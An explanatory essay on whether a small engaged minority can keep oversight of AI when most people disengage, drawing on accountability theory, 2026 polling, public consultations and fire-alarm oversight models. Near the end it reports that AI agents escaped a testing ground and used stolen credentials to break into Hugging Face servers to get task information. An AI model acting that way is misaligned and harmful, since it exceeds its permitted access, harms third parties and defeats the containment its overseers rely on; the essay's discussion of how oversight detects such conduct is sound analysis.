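# Can a small engaged minority keep meaningful oversight of AI if most people disengage?

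## What the question means and how oversight works

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking how companies and governments build and use AI systems, and making them change what they do when they behave badly. In a democracy, this job belongs in principle to everyone. Voters elect the legislators who write the rules, legislators fund the agencies that enforce them, and journalists, courts and campaign groups monitor all of these. In practice, a small number of people do most of this work. The question is whether oversight of AI could survive if nearly everyone else stopped following the subject or taking part.

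Oversight is meaningful if people can find out what AI developers and governments do, judge it, and make them change it even when they don't want to. Disengagement means most people neither follow AI governance nor act on it, whatever opinions they hold. The engaged minority is the few who do both: campaigners, journalists, researchers, lawyers, officials, company insiders and active citizens, along with people who have a commercial stake in the outcome. Mass disengagement is a hypothesis here, not a description of late 2026, when many Americans worry about AI though few help make policy on it.

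Suppose an AI developer has publicly promised to let outsiders test any model above a certain level of capability before releasing it, then releases such a model without the tests. About two hundred people notice: researchers who read the technical documentation, a few reporters, the staff of some campaign groups, one or two legislative aides, and several dozen of the company's own employees. Everyone else is busy with work, children, or other news. What has to happen for the company to change its conduct?

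### The four steps

Someone has to establish what the company did (information). Someone has to hear the company's reasons and decide whether the conduct was wrong (judgement). Someone has to be able to impose a penalty, such as a fine, a court order or a lost election for the official who let it pass (sanction). The company then has to behave differently, by running the tests or withdrawing the model, and keep its promise the next time (correction).

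The first three steps come from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but his definition also fits companies fairly well, and two of its details matter for the two hundred.

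Publishing information does not by itself make anyone accountable, because nobody may be examining it. Bovens includes the possibility of a sanction in his definition of accountability, since without it the actor is merely volunteering an account. More encouragingly for a small group, the body that judges need not be the body that punishes. An ombudsman or an audit office can often do no more than expose waste and suggest a remedy, but it reports to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister, who can put pressure on the agency. Watchers with few powers of their own can therefore rely on those of a more powerful body, provided that it is willing to use them. Interest groups and members of the public often have no such backing, and Bovens doubts whether arrangements that rely on them amount to full accountability.

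Correction deserves its own step, separate from consequences, because this makes it easier to see when a company loses the argument and pays the fine but doesn't change its conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the process into much the same stages but puts correction and consequences together in the last one.

Each step can break while the others hold. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions, among others, to five arrangements that govern AI and to the international system of nuclear inspections, which people often propose as a model for it. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the cases are useful:

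- **Information.** US state courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret. When a defendant's challenge reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the judges could not verify how the program worked. They let courts go on using it, with written warnings and a rule that it must not decide a sentence.
- **Judgement.** In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety commitments, in ways that outside observers said weakened several of them. The observers could criticise the change, but no outside body could require the company to defend it.
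- **Sanction.** The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes what it finds. It cannot require a change to a model or block a release, and a developer can withdraw access whenever it likes.
- **Correction.** Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material. Their agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the underlying violations, and Rost notes that the system often identifies breaches that nobody then remedies.

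Rost is harshest about the voluntary safety commitments of the leading AI companies, finding that none of Bovens's three conditions functions. Those commitments are promises, like the one the developer in the example broke. Accountability can be much stronger where a statute applies. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI before they go on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, hears from advisory committees in public, and can order recalls or withdraw a device's authorisation. Rost rates its accountability as strong, though probably very few patients have ever read one of those summaries. So a working accountability chain does not need many people watching from day to day, if the law has already given the power to punish to somebody whose job is to watch.

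The weakest of the four steps matters most. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Perfect information would raise that to 51 percent. But if sanctions follow only 5 percent of the time, the chain cannot work more often than that, however good the investigators are. Real steps are not independent, since a court that can punish can usually also demand documents. Even so, an engaged minority that is strong in research but weak in power should expect to learn about a good deal of conduct that it cannot change.

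### Three kinds of disengagement

The people who did not notice the broken promise fall into three groups. The first, a latent public, is content. Its members assume that somebody competent is dealing with AI, and they would pay attention if a scandal or a visible harm gave them cause. The second group has given up. Its members may know well what is going on, but they have concluded that nothing they do will make a difference. The third group has lost the means to act. Its members may care a great deal, but they lack a vote that counts, a newspaper that reports on the matter, a court that will hear them, or bargaining power at work.

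Participation figures do not separate people who lose interest from people who are shut out. *Changing Concepts of Democracy* (Schudson, 1998) gives an example from American elections, where turnout fell from 75 to 80 percent in the late nineteenth century to below 50 percent in the 1920s. In between, reformers trying to make politics more rational replaced the ballots that parties handed out with state-printed ones, and attacked the parades and party loyalty that had brought people out to vote. Some voters presumably stayed at home because elections had stopped being fun. But the new ballot also required voters to be able to read, and Schudson says the reforms supplied a new way, and a new excuse, to disenfranchise African Americans and immigrants.

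How people disengage matters for oversight mainly because it changes what a company or an official has to fear. Bovens points out that many actors anticipate a bad verdict and adjust their policies beforehand. A latent public can produce this effect without doing anything, because an executive who believes a scandal would rouse ten million people has a reason to avoid one. People who have given up produce much less of this effect. They may ignore even excellent evidence from an engaged minority, though proof that complaining works might move them. Evidence and encouragement are not enough for people who have lost the means to act. They need an institutional remedy, such as a right to sue, a vote, or a regulator obliged to answer complaints.

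People also move between the groups. A contented person who responds to an alarm and sees nothing happen may not respond to the next one, and rights that nobody uses are easier to take away.

### Democracies have always relied on unequal attention

According to Schudson, the American founders wanted citizens to recognise good character, vote against ambitious men, and leave the issues to Congress. The idea that every citizen should be well informed about policy came later, from reformers in the decades around 1900, and it drew objections almost at once.

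The journalist Walter Lippmann made the best-known objection in the 1920s. He argued that nobody could follow all the business of a modern state, and that asking people to vote on more of it would only bewilder them. In his view, members of the public arrive late, know little of what went before, and leave once the crisis has passed, but they can back one side or the other. He therefore treated public opinion as a reserve of force that could stop people who act arbitrarily but could not work out what to do instead. He added that the public can only come to the aid of someone who has already challenged the arbitrary power, a condition that bears directly on the two hundred.

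The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the conclusion. He agreed that most people need not carry out investigations themselves, as long as they can judge how other people's findings bear on their common concerns. But he thought that experts whom the public never corrects would drift away from it and become a class with interests of its own. He compared the public to a person wearing a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows better how to mend it.

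Lippmann needs the wider public for sanction and for almost none of the other three steps. Dewey also needs it for information, because some of the relevant facts are about how people live and what is hurting them, and specialists can't learn those unless people speak up. A small minority could probably manage alone for a long time on questions for Lippmann's insiders, such as whether an AI system has passed a dangerous threshold in the laboratory. It would start going wrong fairly soon, and might not realise it, on questions much closer to Dewey's concern, such as whether an automated benefits system is treating claimants badly.

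In a 1950 book on American foreign policy, the political scientist Gabriel Almond argued that the general public's mood swung between extremes, such as withdrawal from the world and intervention in it. Verba, Pye and Eulau (2005), in *Gabriel A. Almond*, a memoir of his career, credit him with introducing the concept of "attentive publics", whose steadier interest offsets those swings. Almond located these publics among elites, so they are probably well informed but may not be representative of the wider population.

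In 1964 Philip Converse analysed surveys that had asked the same Americans the same questions three times over four years. On one fairly abstract question, whether government or private enterprise should provide things like housing and electric power, the answers almost perfectly fitted a model in which less than 20 percent of the electorate held firm opinions and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. On other issues more people held firm opinions, but never a clear majority. The groups with firm opinions, which Converse called issue publics, overlapped much less than one might expect. Someone could have real views on race and none on foreign aid, or the reverse. Later researchers have argued that he underrated ordinary voters, but it is hard to avoid his point that different people pay attention to different issues. If it holds for AI, many of those who ignore AI governance will be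 busy with schools or hospitals rather than apathetic. Nor can anyone assume that people who are usually active in politics will take part in overseeing AI.

Schudson's own proposal is the most forgiving. He thinks citizens have an obligation to monitor public life, which is less demanding than an obligation to be informed about it. They scan the headlines for signs of trouble, much as parents at a swimming pool look idle but are ready to move if their small children need them. Such a person is "not an absentee citizen but watchful". This describes the latent public well. It does not describe people who have decided that speaking up is useless, or people who have no way to intervene, although all three groups look equally inactive from the outside.

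Monitoring also depends on news coverage. Nikki Usher (2025) argues in *Post-Newspaper Democracy and the Rise of Communicative Citizenship* that American commercial news media can no longer produce the informed citizen of liberal theory. Schudson asks less of citizens, who need only read headlines, but someone still has to write those headlines and enough people have to see them.

No democracy has ever had all its citizens pay attention to every issue, so that would be a poor standard for judging oversight of AI. It is still unclear how much public inattention, and what kind, oversight can withstand.

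### Four tests

Four questions will serve to judge any arrangement that leaves the work to a few.

*Can the minority find out?* Finding out requires both information and the expertise to judge it. In the example, the two hundred know that the tests did not take place, but they may not know who decided to skip them or what the tests would have shown.

*Can the minority compel change?* This means being able to impose sanctions and force corrections. The minority may hold this power itself, as a regulator does, or rely on a court, a legislature or an electorate that holds it. Persuading a company that was already willing to change does not count.

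Oversight by an engaged minority also depends on legitimacy, or whether that minority can speak for everyone else. Normative legitimacy means that the people bound by a decision have good reason to accept it, and perceived legitimacy means that they do accept it. The two can differ, since a public that is not paying attention may accept a regulator that serves the industry or resent a fair one. The engaged minority includes lobbyists as well as campaigners, and even its most public-spirited members may want things that most people do not.

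Whether people who have disengaged can return depends largely on robustness, meaning an arrangement's ability to keep working under pressure, neglect or attempts to capture it. Arrangements that look sound can be fragile. British ministers created the AI Security Institute without legislation, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. Rost reports that the Food and Drug Administration, despite its powers, has lost about 15 percent of its workforce. If the engaged minority fails or goes astray, the remaining safeguard is that other people can come back and take over, which requires elections, courts and rights that still work. Dewey doubted that this happens easily. emptywheel's *The Public in Dewey's The Public and Its Problems* (2020) quotes his warning that after the public that set up a state's institutions has passed away, the "power and lust of possession" stays with the officials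 it appointed, which he thought was why states so often change their form only by revolution.

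## How engaged the public is with AI governance now

The public could take over from a failing minority more easily if it had stayed fairly engaged. How engaged it is depends on whether we measure opinion, attention, salience (how much the issue affects votes) or participation. People can hold an opinion about AI without paying it much attention. They can follow it closely but vote on other issues, such as grocery prices, and they can vote on it without ever writing to an official or answering a consultation. Among Americans in late 2026, opinion is strong, participation is tiny, and attention and salience are somewhere in between.

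### What people think

In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought that AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The figures come from a poll of 2,140 people that Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* for AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought development was too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

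Most Americans also want more regulation of AI. In October, 66 percent wanted more and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a Democratic-leaning polling project, but 61 percent of the Republicans in its sample wanted more regulation too, as did 57 percent of the people who said they love the technology.

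These voters have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI when the Pew Research Center asked a similar question in July. That was the highest share for any of the twelve policy areas in the survey, followed by the budget deficit at 33 percent. This is a problem for oversight because voting is the main way most people can punish politicians, and a voter who wants stricter rules on AI may not know whom to vote against.

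When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts from outside government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and 21 percent chose the AI companies. Many people therefore seem content, in principle, to let a few others regulate AI, though choosing "independent experts" from a list doesn't show that they would accept a decision made by particular experts.

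Some of these opinions may be little firmer than the near-random survey answers Converse described. In *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research reports the results of two questions about optimism from early 2026. On AI's long-term impact on society, 18 percent of respondents were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic, while on its future development, 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. It is hard to believe that so many people hold a considered view that would produce both results. The wish to slow down looks firmer. Blue Rose found that 57 percent think AI is moving too fast, which is close to AP-NORC's figure despite different wording and a different sample.

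Evidence from other countries is thinner and older. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a 2023 University of Toronto survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. Respondents tended to say that the companies developing AI should be the ones to regulate it, but only 21 percent trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

### How closely people follow the subject

In the summer of 2026, 41 percent of American adults said they pay extremely or very close attention to information about elections and politics, down from 52 percent two years earlier. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults funded by the data organisation USAFacts, reports both figures. The drop is too large for sampling error to explain, but it may be weak evidence of a lasting trend, because 2024 was a presidential election year and that summer's interviews began eight days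 after President Biden ended his re-election campaign.

People did not lose interest in public affairs generally. Close attention to health care slipped only from 47 percent to 46, and attention to foreign affairs stayed at 30 percent, but attention to abortion fell from 41 percent to 24. People seem to stop following particular subjects as events move on while keeping up with others, which fits Converse's idea of separate issue publics.

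AI was not among the twelve topics. The closest to AI governance is perhaps the federal budget, which is also important but technical and remote from most people's lives, and 25 percent said they follow it closely. The share who closely follow AI governance may well be lower. People tend to overstate their interest in serious subjects when an interviewer asks, and news about AI products is much easier to follow than news about who regulates them.

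### How much weight it carries

Few voters treat AI as a top issue, even among those who think it is likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

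If 27 percent of voters expect extinction and 25 percent expect it without ranking AI highly, then only about 2 percent expect it and rank AI highly. So about 7 percent of those who expect extinction rank AI highly, compared with 6 percent of all voters. The 7 percent figure is rough because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make a voter scarcely more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

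Jain and a colleague at the magazine think the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Some respondents may also have given a dramatic answer they don't believe. Others may believe it but choose issues on which they expect politicians to help. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because someone limited to two choices can pick rent and health care and still care about a third issue.

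The number of choices a poll gives respondents matters a great deal. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in contested districts to name a single top priority for Congress. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus* (2026), from a Republican firm, asked for the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Cygnal, another Republican pollster, looked after the November election at what had driven people's votes. The exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) covered data centers, which house AI computers, and how much they had mattered to voters.

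| Date (2026) | What pollsters measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | AI as the top priority for Congress | 1 percent | Navigator Research |
| June | AI as the biggest issue facing the country | 1 percent | Echelon Insights |
| June | AI as the biggest or second-biggest issue | 4 percent | Echelon Insights |
| May–June | AI among the voter's two top issues | 6 percent | Jain |
| October | AI among five priorities for the president and Congress | 21 percent | Navigator Research |
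| November | AI as what drove the vote | 1 percent | Mills |
| November | AI data centres as a major factor in the vote | over 50 percent | CBS News |

Almost nobody considers AI their top concern, but many consider it a lesser one. By comparison, about four in ten midterm voters called the economy the country's most important issue, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). When Pew asked voters in July to say in their own words what they wanted candidates to discuss, AI was not among the subjects named by at least 4 percent. A later Pew poll ranked AI 11th of 16 issues, according to Huang's *美国中期选举* (2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

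AI is becoming more important to the public. Blue Rose ranked it only 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, but no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year. In Navigator's polling, the share of respondents who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent the following August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, level with crime and taxes. Campaign advertising may account for part of the autumn rise, in which case some of it will fade.

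Congressional staff were slow to expect AI to become an election issue. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in the spring, 6 percent of senior staff surveyed included AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November.

Data centres explain much of the gap between 1 percent and over half. Huang cites polls in which just over 40 percent of voters opposed new data centres in the country, but more than 70 percent opposed one near their own community. Ben Green of the University of Michigan attributes the strong feeling to effects that people can see, and Huang lists energy bills among their worries. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters limited data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and that several candidates backed by industry money lost. These results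 show that a latent public exists and can act when, in Dewey's image, the shoe pinches. But voting against a data centre doesn't tell a town whether an AI developer tested its latest model, or give the town any say over that.

Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If that comparison holds, current polls on how important voters consider AI are a poor guide to what voters would do after a serious AI accident. Those polls better indicate how much pressure companies face in the meantime.

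### How many people take part

Governments regularly ask the public what to do about AI, and very few people reply. Aaronson and Moreno compared three of these consultations, choosing countries that had published the comments they received. They listed everyone who responded, grouped them by how they described themselves, and looked at what each government did to publicise the consultation, prepare people for it and use the results.

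Australia received 510 submissions to a discussion paper on responsible AI in 2023, about one for every 52,000 residents. Another 345 people joined an online town hall, and roundtables filled about 200 places. The United States received 326 comments in early 2024 on AI models that anyone can download, about one for every million residents. Colombia received 73 comments on its draft plan for ethical and sustainable AI. The consultation was open for nine days, and the ministry announced it on social media only five days before it closed. More than half of the Colombian comments came from academics, and only one came from someone classed simply as an individual.

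The White House received over 10,000 comments when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, only about one for every 34,000 Americans.

Governments differed in how clearly they showed what they had done with the replies. Australia published an interim response that matched public concerns to planned measures and cited particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards. The American agency mentioned in its report that it had sought comments but did not show how they had affected the report. Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the final plan came out six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content.

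Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, and low participation does not prove that the people who stayed out would have said anything different. Their criticism of the publicity is stronger, since all three governments relied mainly on official websites. They suggest that Australia did best because its consultation overlapped with the report of a public inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated methods to reclaim welfare payments. The scandal may have made people more willing to speak up.

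Signing a petition takes much less effort than responding to a consultation. The UK Parliament petition *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* got 85 of the 10,000 signatures it needed for a government response. It closed on 24 September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, which lists another petition open at the time, to preserve the character of a canal in Wales, with 13,847 signatures.

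The 85 signatures are weak evidence on their own, because anyone can start a petition and most get little support unless somebody promotes them. But other British petitions on AI policy have not done much better. *Mandate AI job impact assessments and transition support for UK workers*, which asked for a fund to help workers displaced by AI, closed with 64 signatures in January 2026, and Anthony Czarnecki's later call for a citizens' assembly had 43 in August. As with data centres, more people act when they can picture the harm. A petition on the UK Parliament site to ban all use of AI in the country attracted 868 signatures, while a narrower one to ban AI for creating images, video and audio had 11,863, enough for a reply.

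### Why concern rarely turns into action

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation, now known as rational ignorance, in 1957. Learning about politics takes time, and one person's effort almost never changes the result, so a sensible person may decide not to learn.

Suppose a better AI law would be worth $1,000 to someone, and she could spend ten hours, worth $200 to her in total, studying the subject and writing to officials. If her effort has perhaps one chance in a million of bringing the law about, its expected return is a tenth of a cent. She would need a one-in-five chance to break even. Even if the law were certain to save her life, and she valued her life at $10 million, the expected return would be only $10. A company that stands to lose $1 billion from the same law can spend $200 on a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it, for an expected return of $1,000, which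 is one reason commercial interests are so prominent in consultations.

This explains the voters in The Argument's poll who expect extinction and do nothing, but only if they are purely selfish. If the woman instead cares about each of 340 million other Americans a thousandth as much as about herself, each person's gain from the law is worth a dollar to her, and the expected return on her ten hours rises to about $340. Very mild altruism is enough to make the effort worthwhile. People also vote in large numbers, even though a purely selfish person would not find it worth the effort. So rational ignorance is a good reason to expect low participation, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

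Part of the reason more people don't take part is that it is hard. The American consultation had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few of them. Anyone who wants to comment on downloadable models has to learn what a model's weights are before saying whether companies should release them. In the AP-NORC survey, only 37 percent of adults said they find it easy to know whether information is true, and Blue Rose found that 57 percent agreed that the world is moving too fast for them to keep up.

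Many people also avoid the news. The 2026 *Digital News Report*, from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, is based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. On average, 42 percent said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 percent in 2017 (Richter, 2026, *Bad News Overload?*), though the comparison is rough because the 2017 survey covered fewer countries. In India the share was 52 percent, according to The Wire, though from a restricted sample. Trust in news is at its lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. People who sometimes avoid the news may still hear about a disaster, but they are much less likely to hear that a company has quietly weakened a safety commitment, which is the kind of change an engaged minority would most often need to raise the alarm about.

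The last obstacle is the belief that taking part makes no difference. In the calculation above, the chance of success was one in a million. For many people it probably feels like zero, which leaves even a generous person with no reason to act. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32 percent of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. In a Blue Rose survey, 64 percent of Americans said their country is rigged for the elite rather than mostly fair. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in several midterm races, said at a *Newsweek* event that voters were less angry about any specific use of AI than about a world moving further out of their control.

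Some of these people are surely right that they have little influence. A Colombian who spent an evening commenting on the draft plan, then saw it reappear largely unchanged six days later, would have good reason to ignore the next consultation.

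## How a few watchers can detect problems on behalf of everyone

A Colombian who ignores the next consultation may lose nothing if somebody else reads the draft carefully and points out its flaws. One person's discovery can serve everyone with almost no extra effort. If a single researcher works out that the developer in the earlier example skipped its promised tests, 340 million other Americans don't need to work it out again. The discovery may not lead anyone to act. But of the four steps in oversight, finding out probably needs mass participation least, and the case for relying on an engaged minority is strongest there.

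### Why legislators wait for complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that the US Congress was overseeing the agencies it had created, but in a way that political scientists who accused it of neglect had missed. The paper distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency is doing, complain about it and seek a remedy, and then wait for complaints to come in.

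Legislators have selfish reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol takes much of their time, covers only a sample of what an agency does, and often finds problems that no voter minds. A complaint shows that somebody minds, and the complainant has already done much of the work. McCubbins points out in *Abdication or Delegation?* that a politician who fixes the problem can also claim credit for it. Agencies that expect complaints may behave better in advance, which is the effect Bovens described, so legislators who rarely think about an agency can still restrain it. McCubbins cites research finding that oversight prompted by complaints is the most common kind in Congress, though Congress also does a good deal of routine checking.

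The people who raise alarms about a decision are usually those it affects. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, includes this in the definition of such people and also considers it a problem with relying on them. An airline will notice a bad aviation rule long before a member of Congress does, but it will also complain about good rules that cost it money.

People cannot raise an alarm about something they cannot see, so the legislature has to give them rights to information beforehand. It also has to give them standing, which is the legal right to challenge a decision before an agency or a court, and hearings or other occasions when officials must listen. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 supplies much of this. An agency must announce that it is considering a new policy, accept comments from anyone with an interest, and connect its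 decision to the evidence it received. For a small group of watchers, the advance notice matters most, because it gives them time to object before the agency has lined up supporters and finished the policy. Congress can also fund groups that could not otherwise afford to take part.

The Act places none of these duties on AI companies, because they are not government agencies. A company does not have to announce that it is about to train a more powerful model, invite comments, or explain why it ignored them. People who want fire-alarm oversight of AI developers therefore have to create equivalent rights or rely on whatever the developers choose to reveal.

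### When an alarm is worth believing

A legislator may learn little from an alarm that anyone can raise without giving anything up. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) uses a mathematical model to work out when she can learn something from it. In the model, an agency proposes a new policy, and the legislator must accept it or keep the old one without knowing which she would prefer if she understood both. Someone better informed tells her that the proposal is better or that it is worse, but may be lying. She can investigate for herself, but the effort may outweigh the benefit.

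A legislator can learn from an alarm if the informant faces a penalty for lying, has visibly given something up to act, wants the same outcome as she does, or expects somebody else to check the claim. Except in extreme cases, no single one of these conditions is essential. But if all four are missing, the legislator learns nothing from the alarm, and if she also lacks the resources to investigate, she has in effect handed her power to the agency.

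Penalties deter lies by making them unprofitable. Suppose a campaign group could raise $100,000 by falsely claiming that an AI model helps people make weapons, and that exposure would cost it $1 million in lost donations. If there is a 5 percent chance that anyone checks, the expected cost of the lie is $50,000, so lying is profitable. At 20 percent, the expected cost rises to $200,000, and lying loses money. Similarly, if a company stands to make $1 billion by launching a model, a $1 million fine would not deter it from falsely vouching for the model's safety, even if exposure were certain. Legislators should therefore still worry about lies that gain far more than the penalty.

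Lupia and McCubbins suggest that legislators encourage competition between informants who disagree, since each has a reason to expose the other's errors. AI companies and their critics disagree, but a company can run its own model to refute a false alarm, perhaps within hours, while its critics often cannot run the tests that would show the company's reassurances are false. Competition therefore exposes the critics' errors more than the company's, unless the critics have access to the same evidence.

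Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, apply similar reasoning to voters and politicians. The informant, whom they call a sentinel, may be neutral, a challenger who wants the politician's job, or an activist who wants the same policy whatever the facts. If voters can't check what a sentinel says, they learn only from one they know to be neutral. A challenger will always call the incumbent incompetent, and an activist, such as an association of civil engineers, will always give the country's bridges a failing grade, so a sensible voter ignores both.

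This changes considerably when voters can check the evidence. A challenger with proof of a blunder will publish it, and voters can believe the proof without trusting the challenger. If a group that opposes nearly every AI product examines one closely and reports nothing, voters also have mild evidence that the product is sound. An engaged minority will always include plenty of people with agendas, but they can still contribute to oversight as long as someone the public trusts, such as a newspaper or a court, can verify their evidence.

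True alarms can still push officials towards bad decisions if some mistakes are easier to expose than others. Suppose an official has to approve or block a medical device that uses AI. She thinks it is safe, and her judgements of this kind are right 70 percent of the time. If she approves it, she has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and the resulting harm would make the news perhaps 60 percent of the time. Her risk of public embarrassment is therefore 18 percent (0.3 × 0.6). If she blocks it, she has a 70 percent chance of being wrong, but patients seldom complain about a useful device they never received, so the mistake would come to light only 20 percent of the time. That lowers her risk to 14 percent (0.7 × 0.2). If she cares mainly about her job, she will block a device that she thinks is probably safe.

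In Cameron and Gordon's model, a less competent official facing a challenger does this whenever the ratio between the two chances of exposure (here 3) is greater than the odds that her judgement is right (here 7 to 3, or about 2.3). The problem goes away if she can prove her successes as easily as the challenger can prove her failures. It may remain if the sentinel is an activist, because the official can adopt the activist's favourite policy, and then both will want to hide bad news about it.

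*Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (Lohmann and Hopenhayn, 1998) makes the related criticism that oversight through alarms leads to biased and inconsistent regulation if the signals are crude compared with what the agency has to regulate. This seems likely to be a problem for AI. A warning that a model is dangerous is simple, but a regulator needs to know who could use the model to do what, how often it would work, and whether they could have done the same with a search engine.

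### Access matters more than numbers

Credible watchers still have to notice the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty people examine an AI system independently and each has a 5 percent chance of noticing a serious fault. The chance that all fifty miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 92 percent. In general, *n* independent watchers who each succeed with probability *p* will find the fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A small group can therefore detect faults fairly reliably for a whole country, even if each member usually misses them.

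Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that none of the fifty has access to the evidence, because it sits in a company's internal records. Their chance of catching the fault falls to about 55 percent (0.6 × 0.92). Ten times as many watchers would raise it only to 60 percent, and it would go no higher even if the entire population watched. Better tools, including AI tools, could help each watcher notice more, but the limit would stay the same. If the original fifty instead had only a 10 percent chance of being shut out, they would catch the fault about 83 percent of the time.

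The watchers also have to be independent of each other. If all fifty read the same company report and follow the same few experts, they will tend to miss the same things. They may then catch the fault no more often than ten independent people would, which is only 40 percent of the time even with full access. A small minority therefore has reason to worry about losing members, especially those who look in unusual places.

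Larger groups also raise more false alarms. Suppose each watcher has a 1 percent chance of reporting a fault in a sound system. Fifty watchers with full access will produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time, and five hundred will do so 99 percent of the time. If one system in twenty is faulty, an alarm from at least one of the fifty means there is about a one-in-nine chance of a real fault. With five hundred watchers, an official learns almost nothing from hearing that someone raised an alarm, since somebody does so for nearly every system. The official could do much better by counting the reports, and better still by checking the evidence behind them, but whoever checks the evidence would also need access.

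### What outsiders can see of AI

Outsiders know most about AI models that are already on the market, because anyone can test them and many researchers do. They know much less about models that a developer is still testing or uses only internally. Serious problems can start in those models, before outsiders have a product to examine.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. These details come from ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. A victim may notice such an intrusion, but working out what the agents did beforehand requires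 the developer's internal records.

OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records related to the attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says that their report helped reveal the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, though its authors called their investigation "brief". This is a fairly good example of a few people detecting problems on behalf of everyone. A small team read the records and published a detailed report in late August, so others could learn what it found without examining the records themselves.

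But METR and Redwood could do this only because OpenAI agreed to it, just as the UK's AI Security Institute can test models only while developers cooperate. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators more access, which *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from three former employees (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), describes as "ongoing, employee-like access". That would be a real improvement, since someone who works inside the company week after week can notice things that a visiting team would miss. But it is still only a promise, and an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing has no legal right to come back.

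Legislators have started to turn some of these favours into duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office must also receive regular summaries of the catastrophic risks developers see in their internal use of models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

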